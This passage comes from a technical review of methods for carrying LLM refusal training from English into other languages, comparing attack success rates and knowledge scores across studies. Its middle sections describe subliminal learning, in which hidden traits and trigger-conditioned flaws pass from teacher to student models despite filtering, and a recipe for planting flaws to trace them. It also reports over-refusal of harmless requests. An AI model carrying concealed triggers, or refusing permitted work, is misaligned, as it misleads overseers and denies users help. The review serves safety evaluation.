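Qwen probably had trouble answering English questions in the expected form, rather than forgetting so many facts. Its average score on the same kind of questions in other languages fell only from 55.2 to 49.9, so it now did far worse in English than in the languages it had known less well. SDRRL pairs some English questions with answers in other languages, which could teach a model to answer English speakers in the wrong language.

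Some of Qwen's apparent loss of safety may have the same cause, since the judge that produced the 57.2% figure also grades how well answers follow instructions. On MultiJail, which labels invalid answers separately, Qwen's English ASR barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.0%. Gemma's rose from 1.3% to 33.7%, so Gemma did become less safe.

### Is the target to blame?

The next table compares English scores on MMLU or its equivalent in other runs that trained on written answers. If copying outputs always damaged English, all of these runs should show large losses.

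| Training and model | Team | Source of the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDRRL, Qwen2.5-7B | Bu and colleagues | Own answers, translated by NLLB | 76.4 | 31.6 |
| SDRRL, Qwen2.5-7B | Qin and colleagues | Own answers, translated by GPT-4o | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | Qin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | Qin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 62.5 | 28.3 |
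| Fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhao and colleagues | Own refusals, translated by Google | 67.7 | 67.3 |

The same method lowered the same model's score by 45 points in one study and by less than one point in another, so the target alone can't explain the drop.

The data may be one cause. Bu and colleagues warn that differences in data quality may have made their comparison methods weaker than originally reported. NLLB's translations were not harmful in every use, since the MLC loss left Qwen's MMLU score at 76.3 when the team trained it with prompts from the same translator. But MLC only has the model read the translated prompts, while SDRRL trains it to write the translated answers, and poor translations probably do more harm when a model learns to produce them. The two teams also used different prompts and possibly different training settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the translator's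 effect.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another factor. Zhao's team used 700 examples and tried rates up to 0.000001, while Qin's team used about 11,200 examples and tried rates up to twenty times as high. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separated some of these factors by varying the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence and the model that writes the training text. In its experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on reasoning tasks, the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. The direction of the KL divergence mainly affected performance on the new task, and which model wrote the text mattered less.

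*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its coding experiment, a model forgot more when it was fine-tuned on its teacher's written answers than when it learned from the teacher's feedback on answers it wrote itself. But that comparison changed both the target and who wrote the text, so it can't show which caused the forgetting.

The third possible cause is that nothing constrains the rest of the model's behaviour. LoRA partly constrains it by training only small added matrices. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on code. Zhang's students still lost 5 to 8 points in maths with LoRA, so LoRA isn't enough by itself.

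Other targets can also do damage. Llama-3-8B lost most of its general knowledge score when it copied the token distributions of a teacher that had seen a finished refusal. In Qin and colleagues' tests, rDPO, a version of DPO for unreliable preference data, lowered the same model's average score across 15 languages from 48.2 to 22.9. Its English score fell only from 62.5 to 57.4, so testing only in English would have missed most of the damage.

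The evidence suggests that changes in the strong domain depend more on the data and training settings than on the target. Copying outputs is still riskier in practice, because it trains the model to reproduce every flaw in the text and the loss contains no reference to the old model. A run that changed only the target, with the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps, would show how much of the risk comes from the target itself. Until then, a developer who has to copy outputs should start with a low learning rate and mix in ordinary English questions paired with the old model's answers.

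### A checklist for the strong domain

The developer should save a copy of the model before training and record its answers to a fixed set of English prompts. After training, the new model should answer the same prompts under the same settings.

1. Harmful prompts: count refusals, harmful answers and invalid answers separately. Small changes need care, since the rise in Llama's English ASR from 2.5% to 5.4% under MPO was a matter of nine prompts out of 315.
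2. Harmless prompts: include both everyday requests and questions that only sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. They help to show whether a fall in ASR like the one under MPO came from refusing too much.
3. Knowledge: use a broad test such as MMLU. If the score falls close to the level of guessing, read some answers before concluding that the model has forgotten anything, because it may be using the wrong language or format.
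4. Reasoning: use problems that the model has to work through in writing. With the slowest moving teacher, Qwen3-8B scored about one point lower on knowledge than with a frozen one, but almost five points lower on maths. Check the starting score too. Before training, the same model solved 51.6% of the MGSM problems in English and 84.4% in Spanish, although the problems were the same. Its later rise to 84.0% in English probably says more about how it presented its answers than about its maths.
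5. Agreement with the old model: compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt. Suppose each refuses 285 of 300 harmful prompts. Both have a refusal rate of 95%, but if they fail on different prompts, their behaviour differs on 30 of them. The measure that Bu and colleagues use between languages, the share of pairs with the same safety label, works equally well between an old and a new model. If the model samples its answers, run the old model twice to see how often it disagrees with itself. Then read every prompt that the old model refused and the new one answers.

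## Checking which flaws came along

Comparing the new model with the old one shows whether the model got worse in English, but not whether the teacher's flaws carried over to Swahili. The most direct way to find out is to use a bad teacher on purpose. Zhao and colleagues did this with MPO by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's English margins with its Arabic, Swahili or Bengali margins. The second column gives the model's average margin in the source language before training.

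| Source of the margins | Margin | Average ASR | English ASR | Arabic ASR | Swahili ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 31.9% | 14.6% | 16.8% | 37.8% |
| English | 1.58 | 6.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 17.0% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 46.4% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.5% | 20.6% | 26.4% | 81.9% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.2% | 35.6% | 51.8% | 84.4% |

The flaw that carried over was probably the small margin, because the team's constant targets of similar size gave similar results. Margin size can't be the whole explanation, since Swahili and Bengali had almost the same margin but ended 14 points apart.

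A student can also end up worse than its source. Swahili's ASR more than doubled when the target was Swahili's own margins, although copying them should have left it unchanged. Training also pulled the safer languages down towards a margin of 0.05, which may have made Swahili less safe too because the languages share weights.

Arabic margins cut the average ASR almost by half, which Zhao and colleagues understate when they conclude that margins from these other languages brought no meaningful improvement. Without Swahili, which got worse, the average fell from 30.7% to 11.1%. A source with clear faults can still help if its margins are well above those of the languages that need fixing.

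### Where flaws are found, and what can carry them

A small margin is a flaw in a model's relative preferences. Other flaws are visible in its answers, hidden in its internal features, or built into judgements that fit one culture but not another.

| Location of the flaw | Example | Targets that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answers | The teacher complies with 3% of harmful requests | Outputs and token distributions |
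| Relative preferences | The teacher barely prefers a refusal to a harmful answer | Margins, and token distributions, from which margins are computed |
| Internal features | The teacher behaves differently after a secret trigger | Token distributions and representations, and sometimes outputs or preference pairs |
| Culture-bound judgements | The teacher gives everyone an American crisis line | All four |

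Reading the training data can reveal flaws in the first row, such as o1-mini's borderline answers. Flaws in the third row are harder to find, because a student can pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to it.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it now often said "owl". The effect depended on teacher and student having the same base model. A Qwen model fine-tuned on numbers from GPT-4.1, for example, did not pick up the preference.

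A theorem in the same paper explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated input respond to changes in the weights. On that input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step, with step size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

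$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input was. If the teacher's change was a training step that lowered some loss, a small enough student step will also lower that loss, or at least not raise it to first order.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at 0, and the teacher moves to (3, 1). The unrelated output is the first weight minus the second, so it is 2 for the teacher and 0 for the student. One step toward matching the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, moves the student to (0.2, −0.2). The second weight moves in the wrong direction, but the student's distance from the teacher still shrinks from 3.16 to 3.05. If the student had started from other weights, the difference in output would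 mostly reflect the different starting points, and correcting it might not teach the student anything about the trait.

Experiments with small image classifiers show the same dependence on shared starting weights. The network has ten outputs for recognising digits and a few extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher trains on digits, and the student trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. In the version in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the student then recognised 75.2% of real digits if it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% if it didn't. Guessing would give about 10%.

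The theorem covers only the first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and later steps could in principle take the student in a different direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked every step of training in 100 runs with three extra outputs. On 78% of the steps, matching the teacher also moved the student towards better digit recognition, though the two directions were almost perpendicular (an average cosine of 0.0075). These small effects added up to an average accuracy of 55.3%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This repair works only for a known flaw, because one has to compute the direction to remove.

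The owl experiment closely resembles the self-distillation of Qin and colleagues, where teacher and student also differ only in their context. The student already has all the flaws in the teacher's weights, so what it can newly acquire is whatever the English context brings out. Developers hope for refusals, but the context could also make the model more likely to assume that the user lives in America. (The theorem assumes a change in weights, so its application to a teacher with a different prompt is looser.)

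### Which targets carry hidden traits

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) compares two training targets on the same data. The researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have learned from web text. The teacher then continued word lists and answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered all digits and anything related to the task out of its responses. One student trained on the filtered text, and the other on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, excluding any the filter would remove.

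The student trained on text learned none of the skill. Its answers explained 0% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 38% for the student trained on probabilities and 92% for the teacher. A simple linear formula explains 27%, so the student trained on probabilities had learned more than a rough trend. The student trained on text did learn the format, since both students always answered with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

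Training on text can transfer more of a teacher's ability when the student already has some of it. In another experiment, a student trained on a teacher's filtered answers to everyday instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Copying outputs therefore transfers fewer hidden traits than copying probabilities, but it still transfers some.

A flaw that appears only under certain conditions can also transfer to the student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Testing it only on prompts without female names would not have revealed the flaw.

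Representations easily carry hidden traits. Li and colleagues trained students to match the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-7B that had a preference for cats, using only a random subset of the 3,584 coordinates. With 500 coordinates, the student chose cats about 88% of the time, almost as often as the teacher. With two to five, it chose them 50% to 63% of the time, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. The MLC loss also matches a shorter vector, so it is unlikely to filter out this kind of trait.

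Preference pairs can pass on a bias even if the biased model writes none of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write number sequences and a biased judge pick the best and worst of five. Both models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Training the student on these choices with DPO raised its preference for the judge's favourite animal, and swapping the labels lowered it. Transfer was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

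Other experiments select pairs from existing datasets by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" raises the teacher's margin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that training on such pairs affects even students built on a different model from the teacher's, so using a different base model is not a reliable defence. These experiments show the student only which of the two answers is preferred, while MPO also copies the size of the preference and so could pass on more of a hidden trait.

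### When traits transfer, and whether filtering helps

Subliminal learning is less reliable than the famous examples suggest. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that instructing the teacher to have a bias produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that a bias in the form of a whole claim did not transfer.

Test results also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with Qwen's standard system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. When tested with that prompt, the student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50.4% of answers. Without it, the rate was 12.9%, barely above the original 8.9%. A developer who tests for inherited traits should therefore include the exact prompt format used in training.

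Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks of LoRA and vanished with full fine-tuning. The rank limits how many directions the added matrices can use to change the model. They concluded that the transfer itself was an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. With a learning rate suited to each rank, the lowest rank transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

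Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also increased transfer, and so did a stronger pull towards the reference model in DPO. Using LoRA or such penalties to protect the strong domain may therefore also help hidden traits transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple changes, and that a general fondness for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences. They mostly tested simple preferences and leave open whether on-policy self-distillation behaves the same way, so the danger for refusal training is plausible but unproven.

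Filtering a teacher's answers can fail to keep a trait from passing to the student. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a favourite country answered ordinary instructions. A language model that knew the country removed every answer in which it detected even a subtle hint of the preference, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found faint traces in the remaining text that human readers and language models could often identify, so at least some of these supposedly invisible signals are visible but very hard to see.

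*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to find the responsible examples by estimating each one's influence on the student. Removing as little as 10% of the data undid much of the effect, but not consistently. Removing *divergence tokens*, where teachers with different biases would have continued differently, worked better. But finding them requires a teacher with a different bias for comparison, which is hard to get if nobody knows what the flaw is.

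### A fresh start leaves abilities behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite effect in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge about weapons, but it often only suppresses it, and a little further training brings it back. The team trained a student model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student picked up the unlearned model's behaviour but not the suppressed ability, which was then much harder to restore.

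The two findings are compatible because the theorem about subliminal learning assumes that the student and teacher share a starting point, and a randomly initialized student doesn't share the teacher's. Lee and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, in which the student is a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise made the removal more robust but also increased the computation needed to retrain the student.

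Transfer between languages normally can't benefit from this, because the student must keep almost everything the original model knows. A student that learns to refuse in Swahili still has the harmful knowledge, and later training may bring it out again. So the developer should repeat the safety tests after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, as Shang and colleagues did with science questions and school maths.

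### When students outgrow their teachers' errors

A student doesn't have to repeat every mistake in its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where small models labelled the training examples for much larger ones. They measured how much of the gap between the two the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

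If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students recovered only about a tenth at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Predicting preferences is closer to alignment, so the result on language tasks is a poor basis for optimism.

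Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explained part of the effect in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Under certain conditions, including that the student can represent the right answer, the student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the disagreement between the two. If two harmful requests should both score 1 for harm and the student can't tell them apart, it must give them the same score.

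- If the teacher scores them 1.2 and 0.6, the student's best fit is 0.9 for both. The teacher's error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and the student's is only 0.02. The missing 0.18 is exactly their disagreement.
- If the teacher scores both 0.6, the student copies it perfectly and inherits the full error of 0.32.

Students can therefore average out mistakes that look random to them, but they learn consistent ones. If a teacher refuses 97% of harmful requests and its failures have nothing in common, the student may do better than 97%. But if all the failures involve forged prescriptions, the student will probably learn that they are acceptable. The errors in MPO with Bengali margins were consistent, since nearly every target was too low. The pattern of a teacher's failures matters as much as their number, so it's worth sorting them by topic and wording before a transfer.

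### Over-refusal and answers in the wrong language

A teacher that refuses too much may look like the best choice if ASR is the only measure. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but also refused 31.8% of harmless ones with similar wording.

To build the test, the team turned harmful English prompts into templates by replacing the dangerous words with labelled gaps. They translated the templates into up to 60 languages and filled the gaps with harmful or harmless terms, so each harmful request had a close harmless counterpart.

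They also trained several models on refusals and helpful answers written by Google's Gemma-4-31B, then ran DPO on pairs of the student's own answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded and the share of harmless ones that the model refused.

| Student | Harmful: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Harmless refused: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
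| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Gemma, the teacher, refused only 3.2% of these harmless requests, far fewer than any of its students did after fine-tuning. Most of the over-refusal in Olmo and Llama must therefore have come from the training, perhaps because the students learned the wording of refusals more easily than the reasons for them. To tell inherited over-refusal from the new kind, the developer has to run the teacher on the same harmless prompts and check whether it refuses the same ones as the student.

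The absolute figures are probably too high. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because a softened or fictional request still sounded harmful to them.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* shows that a model can have a low ASR and still answer in the wrong language. The experiments started with two Llama-3.1 models whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed, so nearly all the refusals afterwards came from the new training. The training set, RefusEU, has harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer. The table gives the average ASR after DPO on different parts of RefusEU.

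| Training languages | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| All 12 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The paper describes training on all 12 languages as the best choice for both models, but its figures support this only for the 70B model. Training the 8B model on English alone gave a lower attack success rate with a twelfth of the data, but the share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 8B model had learned to refuse, and apparently to do so in English. The 70B model kept to the user's language in every version.

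A low-resource source can also transfer poorly even when it contains no bad answers. After training only on Latvian refusals, the 8B model had an ASR of 8.1% in Latvian but 35.0% in English. Training only on English gave 0.9% in English and 6.2% in Latvian. Reviewers had checked a sample of 1,200 preferred answers and found that all were valid refusals, so bad behaviour in the source is unlikely to explain the poor transfer.

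### English ideas of harm

Copying English judgements is reasonable where the same rule should apply everywhere. Zhao and colleagues defend MPO on these grounds, noting that OpenAI and Meta hold users in all regions to the same safety rules. They leave values that differ between cultures to future work. But applying even a shared rule against hate speech requires recognizing local insults, which a model with mostly English safety training may miss.

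Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by filling some of their templates with local groups, institutions and events. The local versions were not harder overall, and most models complied with them slightly less often than with plain translations, but they exposed different failures. With the wording held fixed, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. Oppong and colleagues' localised African prompts barely changed the direction of a model's harmfulness signal, but averages can be similar even when many of the individual mistakes differ.

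The same dataset shows how a judgement made in English can carry over unnoticed. Each harm label comes from the original English prompt, and every translation and local version inherits it. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local extremist group or slur can make a request more serious than its label suggests. A student trained on such labels would learn the English level of severity, even though all its training data was in the right language.

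None of the four targets can fix this, since each copies what the teacher does or represents. People who know the weak domain have to supply the missing judgement. They could write a few hundred cases where the local answer should differ from the English one, such as medicines with different legal status or words that are offensive in only one place. The developer can train on some of these and keep the rest as a test. If the student gives the English answer to the test cases more often after the transfer than before it, the transfer has brought over English assumptions.

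### Planting a flaw and tracking it

Real flaws are hard to trace because nobody has a complete list of them, but a planted flaw is easier to trace because the developer knows what to look for.

1. **Choose harmless flaws of different kinds.** The teacher could refuse all questions about beekeeping in English (visible answers), have a margin of only 0.5 for one category of harmful requests (preferences), answer in French after a female name (internal features), and give everyone the American emergency number (culture).
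2. **Plant each one in a copy of the model, using English prompts only.** Check the copy in Swahili as well, to learn how far the flaw spreads without any transfer. The copy becomes the teacher and the untouched original the student. Because they share their starting weights, this is a demanding test for hidden traits.
3. **Run the transfer once with each target.** Use the same prompts and number of steps each time, but tune the learning rate separately. Add a control run for each target with a clean teacher, since training can cause over-refusal by itself.
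4. **Repeat it with prompts unrelated to the flaw.** For the beekeeping flaw, one set of prompts includes bees and the other doesn't.
5. **Test the students in several ways.** Use the prompt format from training and another one, and ask both direct and open-ended questions. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but kept mentioning the right one in everyday answers. Use enough prompts, too: a flaw that shows up 1% of the time has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 answers.
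6. **Calculate how much of the flaw arrived.** Subtract the control student's rate from the other student's, and divide by the difference between the teacher's rate and the control's. For example, Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher that tried to cheat in every game of chess. A student trained on its number sequences tried in 58.3% of games, and control students in at most 7.3%. So at least (58.3 − 7.3)/(100 − 7.3) = 55% of the flaw arrived.

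If a flaw transfers only with related prompts, cleaning the data or choosing other prompts may be enough. If it also transfers with unrelated prompts, the developer should try a target that has less of the flaw, or a teacher built on a different model, and repeat the test.

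## Comparing the options on the same tests

Four teams have each compared their own transfer method with several others on the same prompts, and each team's method came first. MPO, which copies preference margins, won in its own team's tests and lost in the other three. No one has compared the three methods that beat it with each other.

### Self-distillation and its rivals

Qin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing two versions of self-distillation and eleven rivals on four models. All the training methods used the same harmful questions. The table gives the average ASR across MultiJail's ten languages, with invalid answers counted as failures, and the score on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

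| Method | What it copies | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, MMMLU | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Qwen3-8B, MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 21.2% | 48.17 | 21.7% | 64.65 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers | Outputs | 8.5% | 17.65 | 17.1% | 59.22 |
| SDRRL | Outputs | 12.6% | 34.28 | 14.2% | 65.07 |
| DPO | No teacher | 8.4% | 41.53 | 19.5% | 65.15 |
| MPO | Margins | 11.8% | 47.87 | 12.4% | 64.78 |
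| Steering along a refusal direction | Representations, without training | 22.4% | 44.01 | 23.5% | 64.61 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | Token distributions | 2.9% | 46.57 | 9.9% | 66.88 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | Token distributions | 2.0% | 48.16 | 10.0% | 66.76 |

Self-distillation had the lowest ASR on both models and kept their general knowledge. The order of the other methods depended on the model. On Llama, fine-tuning on written answers gave a lower ASR than MPO but lost most of the knowledge score. On Qwen, MPO did better on both measures.

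The best rival was different for each of the four models: rDPO for Llama-3-8B, MPO for Qwen3-8B, SDRRL for Llama-2-7B, and KTO (which learns from single answers labelled good or bad) for Qwen2.5-7B. Rankings also varied by test. On Llama-3-8B, MPO ranked eighth of the nine trained rivals on MultiJail but first on the PKU-SafeRLHF questions.

Averages also hide large differences between languages. Fine-tuning left Llama's Swahili ASR at 50.8%, while MPO brought it down to 14.9%. Across the other nine languages, fine-tuning averaged 3.8% and MPO 11.5%. MPO even raised the ASR in Bengali, one of its training languages, from 14.0% to 22.2%.

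Steering did not help either model. This is weak evidence against copying representations, because steering involves no training, and the calibrated threshold repair of Aziz and colleagues used a related idea and worked much better.

Self-distillation's longer training time doesn't explain its lead, which held when Qin and colleagues gave three methods 30 minutes each on one GPU. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was 11.0% after self-distillation, 18.3% after fine-tuning and 20.5% after DPO. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 2.7%, 12.3% and 11.1%.

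It is less clear that the lead comes from copying token distributions as such. In another test on Qwen3-8B, the team kept the same prompts and number of training steps but gave the teacher a safe reference answer and weighted all tokens equally. This version also copies distributions, yet its ASR was 12.9%, slightly worse than MPO's 12.4%. The results therefore support a particular recipe, which gives the teacher English context, more than they support copying distributions in general.

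### Representations against margins

Bu and colleagues compared their consistency loss (MLC), which aligns representations, with SDRRL and MPO. They also ran English-only DPO, which MLC adds to. The safety rate comes from PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and higher is better.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, safety rate | MultiJail ASR | MMMLU-lite | Gemma-2-9B, safety rate | MultiJail ASR | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
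| (Before training) | 59.6% | 12.7% | 55.2 | 81.8% | 4.3% | 49.3 |
| SDRRL | 70.3% | 12.6% | 49.9 | 71.9% | 24.5% | 49.7 |
| MPO | 65.5% | 3.9% | 52.3 | 78.9% | 3.1% | 51.1 |
| DPO, English only | 66.4% | 7.1% | 54.6 | 81.5% | 2.8% | 49.3 |
| DPO with MLC | 95.9% | 0.6% | 52.7 | 96.5% | 0.3% | 54.6 |

MLC clearly performed best on safety. MPO lowered Gemma's overall safety rate. It raised the rate in the two weakest languages, Pashto (41% to 71%) and Kurdish (19% to 42%), but lowered it in the other eight, including Swahili (94% to 77%). On MultiJail, however, it made Gemma slightly safer.

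The ranking of MPO and SDRRL on Qwen also depends on the test. SDRRL had the higher safety rate, but its MultiJail ASR was more than three times MPO's.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed MPO, found the opposite order for margins and representations. They compared MPO on Llama-3.1-8B with SDRRL and two representation methods, CLA and LENS. CLA pulls translated sentences together and trains on instructions that cross languages. LENS pulls together the part of the representation that languages share and pushes apart the part that identifies the language.

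| Method | English ASR | Chinese ASR | Swahili ASR | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 14.6% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| SDRRL | 4.8% | 4.1% | 21.6% | 12.4% |
| CLA | 11.8% | 15.2% | 55.6% | 30.2% |
| LENS | 16.1% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 49.8% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

Both results can be right, because "representations" covers very different methods. CLA and LENS are designed to improve general multilingual ability, while MLC adds its matching term to a loss that trains safe behaviour in English. Matching languages more closely is of little use unless something also makes the shared behaviour safe.

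In tests by Yang and colleagues, with training only in English, Chinese and Korean, their method LASA had an average MultiJail attack success rate of 1.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5.3% and 8.1% for MPO. KTO and ORPO, which have no strong-language teacher, also had lower rates than MPO on both models.

### Results from outsiders

Two teams that invented neither SDRRL nor MPO have compared them, so their results are more trustworthy than the inventors' own. Qin and colleagues took their knowledge scores from MMMLU, and Bu and colleagues took theirs from MMMLU-lite.

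| Team and model | ASR before | SDRRL | MPO | Knowledge before | SDRRL | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 58.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 14.2% | 12.4% | 64.7 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Qin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 11.2% | 19.7% | 32.1 | 27.1 | 31.9 |
| Qin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 12.6% | 11.8% | 48.2 | 34.3 | 47.9 |
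| Bu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 3.9% | 55.2 | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Bu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 24.5% | 3.1% | 49.3 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

MPO had a lower ASR than SDRRL on five of the six models, though often by only one or two points. It never lost more than three points on general knowledge, while SDRRL lost 14 on Llama-3-8B. This is fairly good evidence that copying margins preserves general knowledge better than copying outputs as SDRRL does.

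MPO's advantage over plain DPO mostly disappears in other researchers' tests. MPO's inventors reported an average ASR of 6.0% for MPO and 14.7% for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues found 5.3% and 6.6% on the same model, and DPO beat MPO on three of the four models that Qin and colleagues tested.

### Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B

All four teams tested MPO on Qwen2.5-7B with MultiJail's Swahili prompts, so their figures ought to be similar.

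| Team | Swahili in training? | ASR before | After MPO | After the team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | 98.1% | 92.4% | (MPO) |
| Qin and colleagues | No | 99.0% | 56.5% | 33.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | No | 56.0% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Bu and colleagues | Yes | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Even for the untrained model, the two teams' results in Swahili differ by 68 points, very likely because they count invalid answers differently. Qin and colleagues count them as failures, while Bu and colleagues say they follow the benchmark's original settings, which keep invalid answers separate from unsafe ones. In the other nine languages, where Qwen rarely writes nonsense, the two teams' averages are close, at 11.5% and 10.7%.

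Counting invalid answers doesn't explain every difference in the results. Zhao and colleagues also count them, but they found an ASR of 73.0% in Bengali, compared with 34.9% for Qin and colleagues. One difference in method is that Zhao's team had GPT-4o translate each answer into English before judging it.

Bu and colleagues report that after MPO, only 4.4% of Qwen's Swahili answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were safe, yet its Swahili ASR on MultiJail was 0.3%. The likely reason for this apparent contradiction is again the judge's instructions, which let an incoherent answer fail the PKU-SafeRLHF test without counting as a successful attack on MultiJail.

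Adding the safe rate from one test to the unsafe rate from the other roughly estimates how many answers made sense, although the prompts differ. The sum is 95.8% for SDRRL (64.4% + 31.4%) and 4.7% for MPO (4.4% + 0.3%). Qwen probably wrote almost nothing usable in Swahili after MPO, while SDRRL trained it to write coherent answers, about a third of them harmful. This would also explain why SDRRL does better on one test and MPO on the other.

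Even within one study, invalid answers can determine which of two closely matched methods scores better. In Swahili, 57.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers were invalid after off-policy self-distillation and 61.0% after on-policy training, while the unsafe share was the same. The off-policy version has the lower ten-language average, 9.9% against 10.0%, only because the on-policy version gave more invalid answers in Swahili.

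None of these scores penalises an answer for being in the wrong language. A clear English refusal of a Swahili request counts as safe, while a broken Swahili refusal counts as invalid. This favours MLC over self-distillation. After MLC, Qwen often answered low-resource prompts in English, whereas self-distillation trains the student to answer in Swahili, which Qwen does badly.

### Other reasons the rankings differ

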